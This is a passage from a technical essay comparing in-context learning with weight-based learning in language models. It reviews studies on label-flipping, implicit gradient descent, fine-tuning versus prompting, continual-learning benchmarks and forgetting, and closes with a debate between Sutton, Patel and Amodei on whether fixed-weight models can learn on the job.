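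Examples can also too easily override what a model knows. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion weights short descriptions of animals labelled "cat" or "dog". With a balanced set of examples, the models identified dogs correctly between 51% and 86% of the time. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy fell to 12% or less. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, was still right 42% of the time when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", but never when all eight were.

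Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu interprets this as retrieval from a list of labels and argues that it rules out sensible inference. But when every example ends in a nonsense word, another nonsense word is a reasonable guess, and eight "cat" labels in a row are some evidence that the answer is always "cat". The result still shows that the examples can control the answer even when the model has better information. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer could be read from the middle layers before the upper layers replaced it.

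Most of these later tests used open models with 12 billion weights or fewer, much smaller than the strongest models of 2026. If Wei and colleagues' finding about size still holds, larger models should follow swapped labels more readily.

### Unfamiliar rules and more examples

Experiments with swapped labels still use familiar texts. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE could infer rules from unfamiliar material. The models were given nine formal problems, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves leads through a maze. The inputs were mostly strings of arbitrary symbols, and prompts contained up to 100 examples. De Wynter mislabeled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score 95%.

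Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and the best averages usually came with 50 or 100, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. At their best, the models averaged 94% at spotting the sequence "abcabb" in a longer string. They averaged only 61% at deciding whether one string was the reverse of another and 63% on the maze, where guessing would give 50%.

On a related maze problem, average accuracy was 9% when prompts had two examples and no instructions, far below chance because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. With 100 examples, the average was 77%. Some of that rise must come from recognizing what an answer should look like, not from understanding mazes better. Still, the examples carried a lot of information. When random words replaced the instructions, accuracy started low but came close to normal with enough examples.

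Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning formally counts as learning but is not robust, because the formal definition requires low error on inputs from any distribution, which is a demanding standard. Conventional learners trained for the study, such as decision trees and small neural networks, also got worse on shifted inputs in every task except the one about even and odd numbers of zeros. They beat the average prompted result on half of the tasks they attempted, but they had 2,000 examples to learn from, 20 times as many as the longest prompt.

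All four models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but predicted that they would do better. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. Results for shifted inputs also vary a great deal between models. Mueller et al. (2024), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on tasks that require sensitivity to sentence structure. The make-up of a model's training data and the kind of supervision it received explained more of the variation than its size did, and models trained on code generalised better.

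Recognition and learning are best seen as the ends of a scale, as Brown and colleagues suggested for GPT-3 in 2020. Niu et al. (2025) similarly concluded in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Classes that separate as examples accumulate

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, looked for signs of learning inside the models, using labels for categories that had no existing names. They recorded the vector a model computed for each of a set of sentences. They then drew a line through the space of vectors and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where it fell along that line. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of the next one.

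Some of the lines followed directions in which the sentences' vectors varied a lot, and others directions in which they hardly varied. One followed the human labels that came with the dataset. The test covered eight models with between 1 and 27 billion weights, using sentences about everyday moral judgements, and included four other datasets for one of the models.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples when the labels followed a prominent direction, and much less when they followed a weak one, even after hundreds of examples. Before learning, the models' internal vectors for the two classes formed overlapping clouds of points. As examples accumulated in the easier tasks, each cloud became more compact and the two became easier to separate with a flat boundary. Across all conditions, the correlation between accuracy and this ease of separation was 0.83.

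Neuroscientists similarly describe vision as a series of stages that gradually untangle the brain's responses to different kinds of object. In the language models, the untangling happened as the prompt grew, while the weights stayed fixed. But a correlation between geometry and accuracy does not show that one caused the other, and the tasks were all two-way choices along a straight line.

The models cannot have memorised the labels, because the researchers generated them from each model's own vectors. But learning worked best for distinctions that training had already made prominent, and these may correspond to things the model had learned well, such as topic or tone. Von Oswald and colleagues' small transformers similarly kept features fixed in their weights and found a new combination of them in context.

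Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning procedures. The best match was a prototype learner, which averages the vectors it has seen in each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. It predicted the models' answers better than online gradient descent, which adjusts a set of weights after every example in proportion to the error. Some of the other procedures were more accurate than the language models on the same vectors, so the models were not using all the information available.

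### The dispute over gradient descent

In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicitly performing gradient descent that changes their activations instead of their weights. If this were true, in-context learning and ordinary training would be two versions of one process. There are three kinds of evidence for the claim, but none of them establishes what large models do.

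The first kind comes from small transformers such as those of von Oswald and colleagues, which learned to behave like gradient descent when trained on regression problems. Those networks were trained and tested on the same type of problem, and each prompt contained everything needed to solve it. A prompt that lists three countries with their capitals and ends with Germany is different, because the answer is already in the weights and gradient descent has no obvious quantity to fit. The match was also exact only for linear attention. Deeper networks followed a variant of gradient descent with an extra parameter that the researchers tuned, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

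The second kind of evidence is algebraic. Von Oswald and colleagues showed by construction that linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues instead started from attention and argued that it can be described as gradient descent if its values are treated as gradients. But this description applies equally to a network with random weights, which cannot learn, and so does Dherin and colleagues' description of implicit weight updates. Treating the values as gradients would be informative only if they behaved like the errors of some loss and the layers reduced that loss.

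Dai and colleagues also compared the effect of examples in the prompt with the effect of training on the same examples in real GPT models. They used one training step per example, in the same order as in the prompt, and changed only the weights that produce keys and values. Some of the resemblance they reported follows from these choices. They found that the two sets of changes were more like each other than like random changes, but this is a weak comparison, because any two changes that improve a model's answers are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble noise. The attention patterns had a similarity of at most 0.69, where identical patterns would score 1.

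Later work by Dherin and colleagues on implicit weight updates strengthened the case for the idea, but none of their tests used language, so the claim about large models remained open.

A prototype learner can be almost the same as a single step of gradient descent, so Xiong and colleagues' comparison, which bears directly on large models, may count less against gradient descent than it first appears to. Suppose class A has examples at (2, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has examples at (1, 2) and (1, 4). Their averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3). A new input at (3, 2) is nearer to A's average, so the prototype learner answers A.

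Now let a linear model start with weights of zero, with a target of 1 for class A and −1 for class B. One step of gradient descent on all four examples gives weights proportional to

(2, 1) + (4, 1) − (1, 2) − (1, 4) = (4, −4)

The output for the new input is proportional to 4 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 4. This is positive, so the answer is again A. The two methods agree on every input here because the classes are the same size and their averages are equally far from zero. So Xiong and colleagues' result is evidence against a learner that corrects its errors after every example, but not against one that takes a single step.

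The case that large models learn through activity is largely unaffected if they do not run gradient descent. Their weights are still fixed while their answers improve, and researchers can still move a task from one prompt to another by copying activations. The proofs that a fixed-weight network can run a learning algorithm remain valid because they don't depend on which algorithm large models use. The prefrontal theory doesn't require gradient descent in the inner loop either, since its inner algorithm can differ from the one that trained the weights.

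The language models in Xiong and colleagues' experiments made little progress on weak distinctions after hundreds of examples. A linear model that kept taking gradient steps on the same vectors could eventually learn such distinctions, as long as the vectors contained them. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that learning from a prompt must be as powerful as training because the two are the same process.

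## Learning from context against learning by weight change in large models

If learning from a prompt and learning by training are different processes, a model may learn different things from the same material depending on which is used. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put a set of documents in the prompt of one copy of the model and fine-tuned another copy on the same documents, usually for 200 to 1,000 gradient descent steps. They then asked both copies questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

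### Reversed relations and syllogisms

The clearest difference came from a dataset by Berglund and colleagues that describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description, and the model had to pick the right name out of four. The model was almost always right when its prompt contained all the sentences, but the fine-tuned copy was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. The copy had also been trained on a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and it always preferred names it had seen in that position.

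The way models are trained may explain this. When a sentence begins with "Daphne Barrington", gradient descent makes the description more likely given the name. No training sentence about her requires the model to predict the name from the description, so training doesn't strengthen that link. In a prompt, the film's title comes after the name, so the title's vectors can already carry the name, and attention can retrieve it with the kind of lookup that linked "trastin" to "green".

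The advantage of context over fine-tuning varied with the material. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked models whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context also did better here, but by a smaller margin. Another dataset had 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these syllogisms, and context did much better than fine-tuning.

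The richest dataset contained 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Learning from context had a moderate advantage over fine-tuning overall and a larger one on reversals and syllogisms, but almost none on categories about which the articles stated only a single fact. Fine-tuning could reverse some relations in this dataset, perhaps because the model could use related facts to infer them. For example, if a model learns that birds include eagles, also learning that eagles have wings can help it conclude that eagles are birds.

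The comparison was not perfectly even. On the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse as the prompt grew. The prompted model did better with less text, but it needed the text to be shorter. All the main experiments used one model from 2024, and the invented words may have made the tasks harder than real tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They gave a model the documents in its context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. On the celebrity dataset, fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and on the other datasets it often did better. The weights could evidently hold the reversed facts, but ordinary training on the original sentences did not put them there. In the combined method,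 the model's activity works out what follows from the text, and the weight change stores the result.

### Hundreds of examples and a grammar book

Fine-tuning often needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and context windows can now hold that many. Lampinen and colleagues cite three 2024 studies, by Agarwal, Anil and Bertsch, each with colleagues, in which models kept improving on difficult datasets as the prompt grew to hundreds or thousands of examples. This is evidence that the models were doing more than recognising a familiar task, which usually takes only a few examples. It is not conclusive, because similar tasks take more examples to tell apart.

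A whole language is harder to learn from a prompt. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues published a test in which a model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, with a grammar book in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of the improvement came from the book's example translations and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models were using the book much as they use a few-shot prompt, so success on the test doesn't show that they can study rules and apply them.

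### The cost of keeping everything in the context

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. Reading 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons in each attention head, and reading 100,000 takes about 5 billion. Saving the cache avoids repeating this work, but the model still has to compare every token it writes with the whole cache. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, give this recurring computation as a main reason to store reusable information in parameters, where it doesn't lengthen the prompt.

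A model with a long context window may not be able to use all of it, as Mai and Attia (2025) noted when they introduced *HELM Long Context*, a set of tests with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. One difficulty is that the cache keeps facts that later text has made out of date. If a story says that John has a knife and later that he gave it to Mary, the cache contains both sentences, and the model has to work out which is current. A memory that overwrites old values, like the fast weights with the delta rule, would hold only the later fact. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026) tests whether models can follow such changes through long documents.

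Researchers can address these problems without changing the weights. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) describes work at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington on models that edit their own context, and reports substantial gains in performance and efficiency. A model that deletes what it no longer needs can work for longer within the same window, but it has to judge correctly what it will need later.

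The last drawback of learning from context is that the model loses what it learned when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model knows only what it learned in training and what is in its current context. The comparison fits the model itself, but a deployed system can also save notes and files for a later session.

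### Tests of learning new material from context

Most few-shot tests use tasks that could have appeared in a model's training data. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CL-bench* to test whether models can learn material they could not already know. Experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, with 1,899 tasks. Some contexts describe invented things, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real material or use obscure and very recent sources. When the researchers gave a model the tasks without the contexts, it solved less than 1% of them.

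With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Models averaged about 11% in the hardest category, which required them to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, raising its average from 21.2% to 23.7%.

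These low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task has a checklist averaging 16.6 requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets them all. If a model met each requirement 90% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass a task of that length only about 17% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster and the checklists vary in length, so this is only an illustration, but a model could score 17% after learning most of what was in the context.

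In one task, Gemini 3 Pro was given a manual for controlling delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material with a command that would skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, which was not in the manual. But the procedure it wrote instead left out the required request for airspace, along with the drone's number and destination. The response met two of the four requirements.

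Dou and colleagues found that more than half of each model's failed answers ignored something in the context, and at least 60% misused something in it. Answers in the wrong format were also common. The needed information was usually available, since *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or context. It also found that twelve methods for handling context brought only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

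Scores fell as the input grew, most steeply for Claude Opus 4.5, whose success rate dropped by more than 20% between inputs under 15,000 tokens and those over 120,000. A similar test with images, *CLBench-V*, covered six models, and the best scored 0.28 overall.

CL-bench does not compare learning from context with learning by weight change, because nobody fine-tuned the models on the contexts. Its low scores could therefore come from difficult material, weak reasoning or the limits of learning from context.

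Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of 301 tasks in six sequences, comes closer to testing whether a system improves with experience. According to its abstract, the tasks in a domain share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only by retaining something from earlier tasks. The abstract also lists dedicated memory systems among those evaluated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranked first of 12 systems, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, earned 0.185 at a higher cost. The gap is small, but it suggests that extra tooling did not easily beat a record of past tasks in the prompt.

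The models in these tests date from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Newer models are considerably stronger, so these scores are not a limit on what models can learn from context.

### Adding plasticity to a transformer

Researchers can also let some of a transformer's connections change as it reads. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, compared two ways of doing this with a version whose weights stayed fixed. Each plastic layer had trained weights plus a set of fast weights, which started at zero for every new sequence. The fast weights changed at each step according to this rule:

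new fast weight = (1 − η) × old fast weight + η × α × change

Here α is a learned rate for each connection, and η is a signal the network produces to control how strongly all the fast weights change at that moment. When η is 0, the fast weights stay the same, and when it is close to 1, the new change almost replaces them. In the Hebbian version, the change to a connection is the product of the activity at its two ends. In the gradient version, the network produces its own error signal, and the change comes from the gradient of that error.

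The table shows the averages of three training runs.

| Task | Fixed weights | Hebbian | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat five items after a delay (recall) | 72.1% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Remember five pairs of cues and rewards (error) | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Classify photographs after one example of each class | 28.9% | 31.9% | 27.4% |
| Classify handwritten characters after one example of each class | 19.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
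| Fit a function from ten examples (error) | 1.997 | 1.546 | 1.589 |

Fixed weights had the lowest error on the cues and rewards, which Chaudhary attributes to how little there was to remember. Both kinds of plasticity clearly reduced the error on the last task, but on the first two the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The classification results are weak evidence for plasticity, because guessing among five classes would give 20%. On handwritten characters, the network with fixed weights learned nothing useful, and the Hebbian one learned very little. In earlier work, recurrent networks with the same Hebbian rule reached 55.5% on the photographs, and similar networks with fixed weights reached 39.9%. The datasets were also tiny, with 50 to 150 sequences per task. Von Oswald and colleagues needed thousands of training tasks before a transformer learned to behave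 like gradient descent, so Chaudhary may have compared plasticity with a transformer that had too little training to learn in context. The gradient version also became unstable in eight-layer networks.

Test-time training applies the idea to long text. The model treats what it has just read as training data and takes gradient steps to predict it better, so its weights come to hold a compressed version of the text. NVIDIA researchers tested one such method, TTT-E2E, in models with 3 billion weights. They found that as the context grew, it scaled better than the other methods on loss and response time taken together. They write that it shows "a sign of life" on the problem of long context. Compression loses detail, and they compare this to a person who, years after their first machine learning lecture, may not remember the lecturer's first word but may still benefit from what the lecture taught.

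*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a related design that updates a memory module while the model runs. Both designs rely on more than the trained weights of ordinary attention. They are evidence that weight change can reduce the resources needed to process a long context, and therefore that activity alone is not the most efficient way to handle one.

### Writing experience into parameters

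Huang and colleagues group many such designs under the name "in-parameter memory". A system has this kind of memory if a separate procedure turns information into parameters that the model then uses as a distinct component when it runs. This definition excludes ordinary fine-tuning, which merges new information into the existing weights, and the key-value cache, which is a by-product of reading.

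A common way to change a model's weights is to add a small adapter to a large weight matrix. If the matrix W is 4,000 × 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers. The adapter is the product of a 4,000 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4,000 matrix A, which together contain only 64,000 numbers. The model computes with W + BA, and an operator can remove the adapter by going back to W.

Training an adapter for every new document would be slow. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* instead trains a second network once, which can then read a document and produce an adapter in a single pass. The adapter exists before any question arrives and applies to every question after that, so it counts as a real weight change, unlike the implicit patches of Dherin and colleagues. The second network also learns quickly while its own weights stay fixed, much like the fast-weight programmers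 of the early 1990s.

*ReTTT* (2026) proposes a similar step for an AI agent in the middle of a task. The agent reflects on what has happened, keeps a written record of useful procedures and trains fast weights on that record. These weights last for only one episode, so the proposal addresses the demands of a long context more than the loss of what was learned when a session ends.

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, aims to address that loss by letting models keep absorbing new facts after deployment. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues describe a model that alternates between a waking phase, in which it takes in new information, and a sleep phase with two parts. During consolidation, the model activates some unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have learned, leaving older parameters unchanged. During dreaming, it writes its own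 training material, and the system rewards material that improves the model's performance.

The researchers measured how well the method stored facts by training models on passages and then asking them questions without showing the passages. The table gives the accuracy after one passage and after 200.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
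| Fine-tuning on the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Fine-tuning on the passages themselves barely helped. Most of the gain came from material the model wrote for itself, which fits the finding of Lampinen and colleagues that fine-tuning generalises better when a model first works out the consequences of a text. SEAL already worked this way, and the improvement over it was only two or three percentage points. None of the systems had the passages in its prompt, so the results do not show how far the stored knowledge falls short of rereading the text.

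In a test on abstract visual puzzles, sleep raised a model's success rate to 80%, compared with 0% for in-context learning and 10% for test-time training. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had already removed puzzles that standard methods could not solve. The model also had only about a billion weights, so it is a poor representative of what large models can do in context.

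### Forgetting

Large models also suffer from the catastrophic forgetting that made small transformers lose one strategy as they learned another. Suppose that a network stores the label of each word by the delta rule, with green as 1 and blue as −1. "Trastin" has the key (1, 0) and "ordaby" has the key (0.6, 0.8). After the network learns that trastin is green, its weights are (1, 0). For ordaby, which is blue, these weights predict 0.6, an error of −1.6, so the rule changes them to

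(1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The prediction for ordaby is now exactly −1, but the prediction for trastin has fallen from 1 to 0.04. The two keys overlap, so a change for one word affects the other. A cache would have kept a separate record for each word.

The weights (1, −2) would give the right answer for both words, so the network has enough capacity to learn both. As with blocked training in the small networks, it forgets because it learns the words one after the other. Alternating between them would bring it close to these weights, which is why many methods against forgetting have the model rehearse old examples. Others limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks or train the new model to imitate the old one. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that new updates usually overwrite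 earlier knowledge in large models, and that these remedies become difficult to use at that scale. For example, protecting important weights requires estimating and storing the importance of each weight.

Many methods therefore confine new learning to small modules, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes. An adapter can leave the original weights untouched, but a system that keeps adding adapters needs a way to select which to use, and one that keeps rewriting a single adapter can still lose what that adapter learned earlier.

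Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues compared in-context learning, fine-tuning and sleep on Kalamang and Manchu, two languages absent from the models' training data. The models translated into English after learning either one language or both in sequence. In-context learning worked for each language separately, but when the languages came in sequence, its scores dropped to around the level of a model that had learned neither. Fine-tuned models forgot at least one of the languages and scored below in-context learning on at least one. A model with three stages of consolidation kept almost all of what it had learned from each language separately.

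This is the most direct evidence that a large model needs more than its context to learn one thing after another, though it comes from the method's developers and involves only two languages. It is also evidence against simple weight change as the solution. The sleep method did well because it combined learning in context with a careful transfer to new parameters.

Changing a model's weights also makes it harder to certify. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in a deployed model is the loss of certification, because the benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests that a model accumulates between release and retirement all refer to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights while the released file stays the same. It is less clear whether the old reviews should still count, since a model that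 has learned something may behave differently even if its file has not changed. A prompt can also change behaviour, but its effect ends with the session, and the next session starts from the weights that the reviewers tested.

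## Deployed systems and the argument over fixed weights

Most deployed language models begin every session with the same weights, and critics conclude that such systems cannot achieve flexible cognition. Testing that conclusion requires a definition of flexible cognition. A reasonable one covers doing an unfamiliar task, adjusting when a rule changes, combining familiar parts in new ways, and keeping what one has learned.

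A single invented card game could test all four. A researcher makes up the game after a model's training has ended, gives the model a rulebook and a few sample rounds, and checks whether it can play a new round. The researcher then changes the winning suit without saying so and counts how many rounds the model needs to adapt.

Recombination takes more care to test. Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 possible sentences. A speaker who knows the 20 words and one who has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences would give the same answers. Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker also understands it with the other predicates. The researcher can similarly show the model a new card in one combination and check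 whether it can use the card in the rest.

A month later, the researcher opens a new session and asks for another round without providing the rulebook. A model with fixed weights will fail this part unless an external system has stored the rules, because they were invented after its training ended.

### An argument with two meanings of "learning"

The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. Flexible cognition requires learning.
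2. Learning requires weight change.
3. A deployed model's weights are fixed.
4. Therefore, a deployed model is incapable of flexible cognition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it requires rejecting one of them. In-context learning is a counterexample to the premise that learning requires weight change. GPT-3 got better at restoring garbled words as examples were added to its prompt, even though its weights did not change.

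A sceptic can answer that this is not real learning, because the model is the same afterwards. That objection looks convincing only if "learning" changes meaning partway through the argument. If it means a lasting change in the weights, the sceptic has to explain why flexible cognition requires it. Someone who picks up a new card game and copes when the winning suit changes doesn't obviously need such a change. If "learning" has its ordinary meaning of getting better through experience, flexible cognition plausibly does require it, but fixed-weight networks can learn in that sense.

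The argument is stronger without the disputed word. One version is that a flexible mind keeps what it learns, while a model's activations last only as long as its context. This is true of the model alone, and the card game's final test would reveal its failure to retain what it learned. The argument does not settle whether a model with a notebook would do better.

Another version of the argument is that a flexible mind copes with situations unlike any it has met, whereas in-context learning often gets worse as tasks move away from the training data. The networks that placed animals on ordinary grids but failed on rotated ones are a clear example. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, however, so this version needs a measurement of how quickly each declines, and a fixed-weight system could in principle decline more slowly than a person.

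A sceptic can also point out that every network that learns in context acquired the ability through earlier weight changes. Nobody disputes this, and the prefrontal theory likewise holds that synaptic changes build the circuit that later learns through its activity. But once the circuit exists, it may not need further weight changes. Dependence on training implies a limit on deployed models only if a learner must keep changing its weights as it meets new things.

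### Sutton's case for learning in the weights

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, makes that additional claim. In podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models have no real predictions about the world, because an unexpected event neither surprises them nor leads them to change. Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem often abandons a failing approach and starts again with another, so it does have this kind of flexibility within a context. Sutton did not change his view, and added that a continual learner would store new information in its weights and so wouldn't need to hold it in a context window.

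A model that has read "trastin green" predicts "green" after "trastin", and if the text then relabels the word, it can change its prediction. Sutton is therefore mistaken if he means that nothing changes in a model when events contradict its expectations. If he means that nothing lasting changes, he is right about an ordinary deployed model. He put the claim in terms of lasting change the following year, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). When the interviewer suggested that assistants store memories about their users and learn in context, he answered, "Their weights never change."

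Richard Sutton's main reason for thinking that learning must continue is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on the part of the world the agent is in. Someone starting a job, for example, has to learn what its particular clients like, which no training set could have included.

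This is a good argument against the hope that training could teach a model everything in advance, but it doesn't show that the weights must change, since a prompt can contain a client's preferences. Sutton insists on weight changes because training a language model also created the concepts the model thinks with, and he wants that process to continue. This argument is harder to answer. Von Oswald's small transformers kept their features fixed and learned only new combinations of them in context, and the larger models that Xiong and colleagues tested made little progress on distinctions that training had not made prominent. If a job depends on a distinction that a model has never formed, a longer prompt may not supply it.

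Javed is less strict about the context. He accepts that new text changes a model's state and that the model uses the change in its next prediction, and he thinks a good learner could use both state and weights. To illustrate what weights are for, he cites people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain can therefore replace the foundation of a skill after relying on it for decades. This is weak evidence about learning that takes minutes or hours, where the case for activity substituting for weight changes is strongest.

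The premise that deployed weights are fixed also has exceptions. Javed named two models from Cursor, a programming software company: Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and Composer. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and then makes one update to the shared model. A user cannot teach such a model something specific, because the update combines data from everyone.

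The company needs data from many users because updating a large model on a single example tends to damage what it already knows. Sutton calls this catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size. In the earlier example, a network with weights (1, 0) knew that trastin, with the key (1, 0), was green (1), and then had to learn that ordaby, with the key (0.6, 0.8), was blue (−1). The ordinary rule changed both weights and nearly erased trastin. Suppose instead that the first weight has a step size of 0 and the second a step size of 1.5625. The error is still −1.6, so the second weight changes by

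1.5625 × (−1.6) × 0.8 = −2

and the weights become (1, −2), which give 1 for trastin and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for ordaby. The network has learned the new word from one example without losing the old one.

The example works because its step sizes were right, but finding the right ones for billions of weights is difficult. Sutton proposes that the network learn the step sizes as well as the weights. He also proposes an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps adding units with new random weights, because a network trained with ordinary backpropagation gradually loses the variety it starts with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from the beginning with these methods, since a network must learn how to learn along with everything else. Their preferred learner would therefore also depend on an outer loop, although one that never stops. The work is still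 at the research stage, and the two have a commercial interest in the argument because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the learner.

### Learning a job

Patel agrees with Sutton that the lack of continual learning is important, but not that language models are a dead end. Patel (2025) wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for producing the podcast, and concluded that it is hard to get humanlike labour out of models because they lack some fundamental capabilities. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed.

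Patel made this case to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel's example was a human video editor, who over six months learns the tastes of the audience and the employer. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but Patel had found no way to help it improve steadily, as one could with an employee.

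Amodei answered that two existing kinds of learning "may just be enough". Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning resembles learning on the job, though he called it a little weaker and shorter-term. He pointed out that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 67 hours to read a million words, so the comparison is fair for reading. An editor's six months also include attempts, mistakes and corrections, which a model gets only if somebody puts them in the context.

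He said he did not know for sure that long contexts make weight change unnecessary, and that there might be gaps. He added that Anthropic was also working on letting a single model learn on the job, with a good chance of success within a year or two. He thinks most of the economic value will arrive without on-the-job learning. He guessed that in one to three years, an employer would have no preference between a human editor and an AI system after each had worked for them for six months.

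Patel suggested that a model might need a context of 10 million or 100 million tokens to hold six months of work. At Llama-3-70B's rate, the cache for 100 million tokens would take about 33 terabytes. Amodei called this an engineering problem, and suggested that models get worse on long inputs partly because developers train them on shorter ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* concludes instead that replacing continual learning with ever longer contexts will run into a bottleneck on long tasks. Neither prediction is backed by a test on six months of real work.

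Discussing programming, Amodei said that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, although a new employee might need six months to understand the code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is an "external scaffold of memory", which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his view, because a model that reads the code into its context learns there what the employee took months to learn.

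Both can be right, because the programming case shows that fixed weights are no obstacle when someone has already written down what the worker needs to know. It is weaker evidence about jobs in which people carry the knowledge in their heads. Amodei's solution for the editor was to have the model read the history of past edits, watch earlier interviews and question the staff. That amounts to writing the knowledge down first, and some of it may be hard to put into words, as when an editor can feel that a cut is wrong but cannot say why.

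Patel also suspects that models generalise less readily than people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If a humanlike learner were close, there would be little point in teaching it these skills beforehand. Amodei answered that the aim is to make models generalise, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and generalised better. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. This fits the finding that small transformers learned a general method only when trained on thousands of tasks, not 128. But the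 need for so much variety also supports Patel's suspicion.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, took a third position in 2025, arguing that what Patel describes is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model that could search a well-organised record of someone's work would seem to adapt quickly, and the newsletter expected this around 2027. It therefore disagrees with Patel about whether the missing ability belongs in the model.

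### Hoel's argument about consciousness

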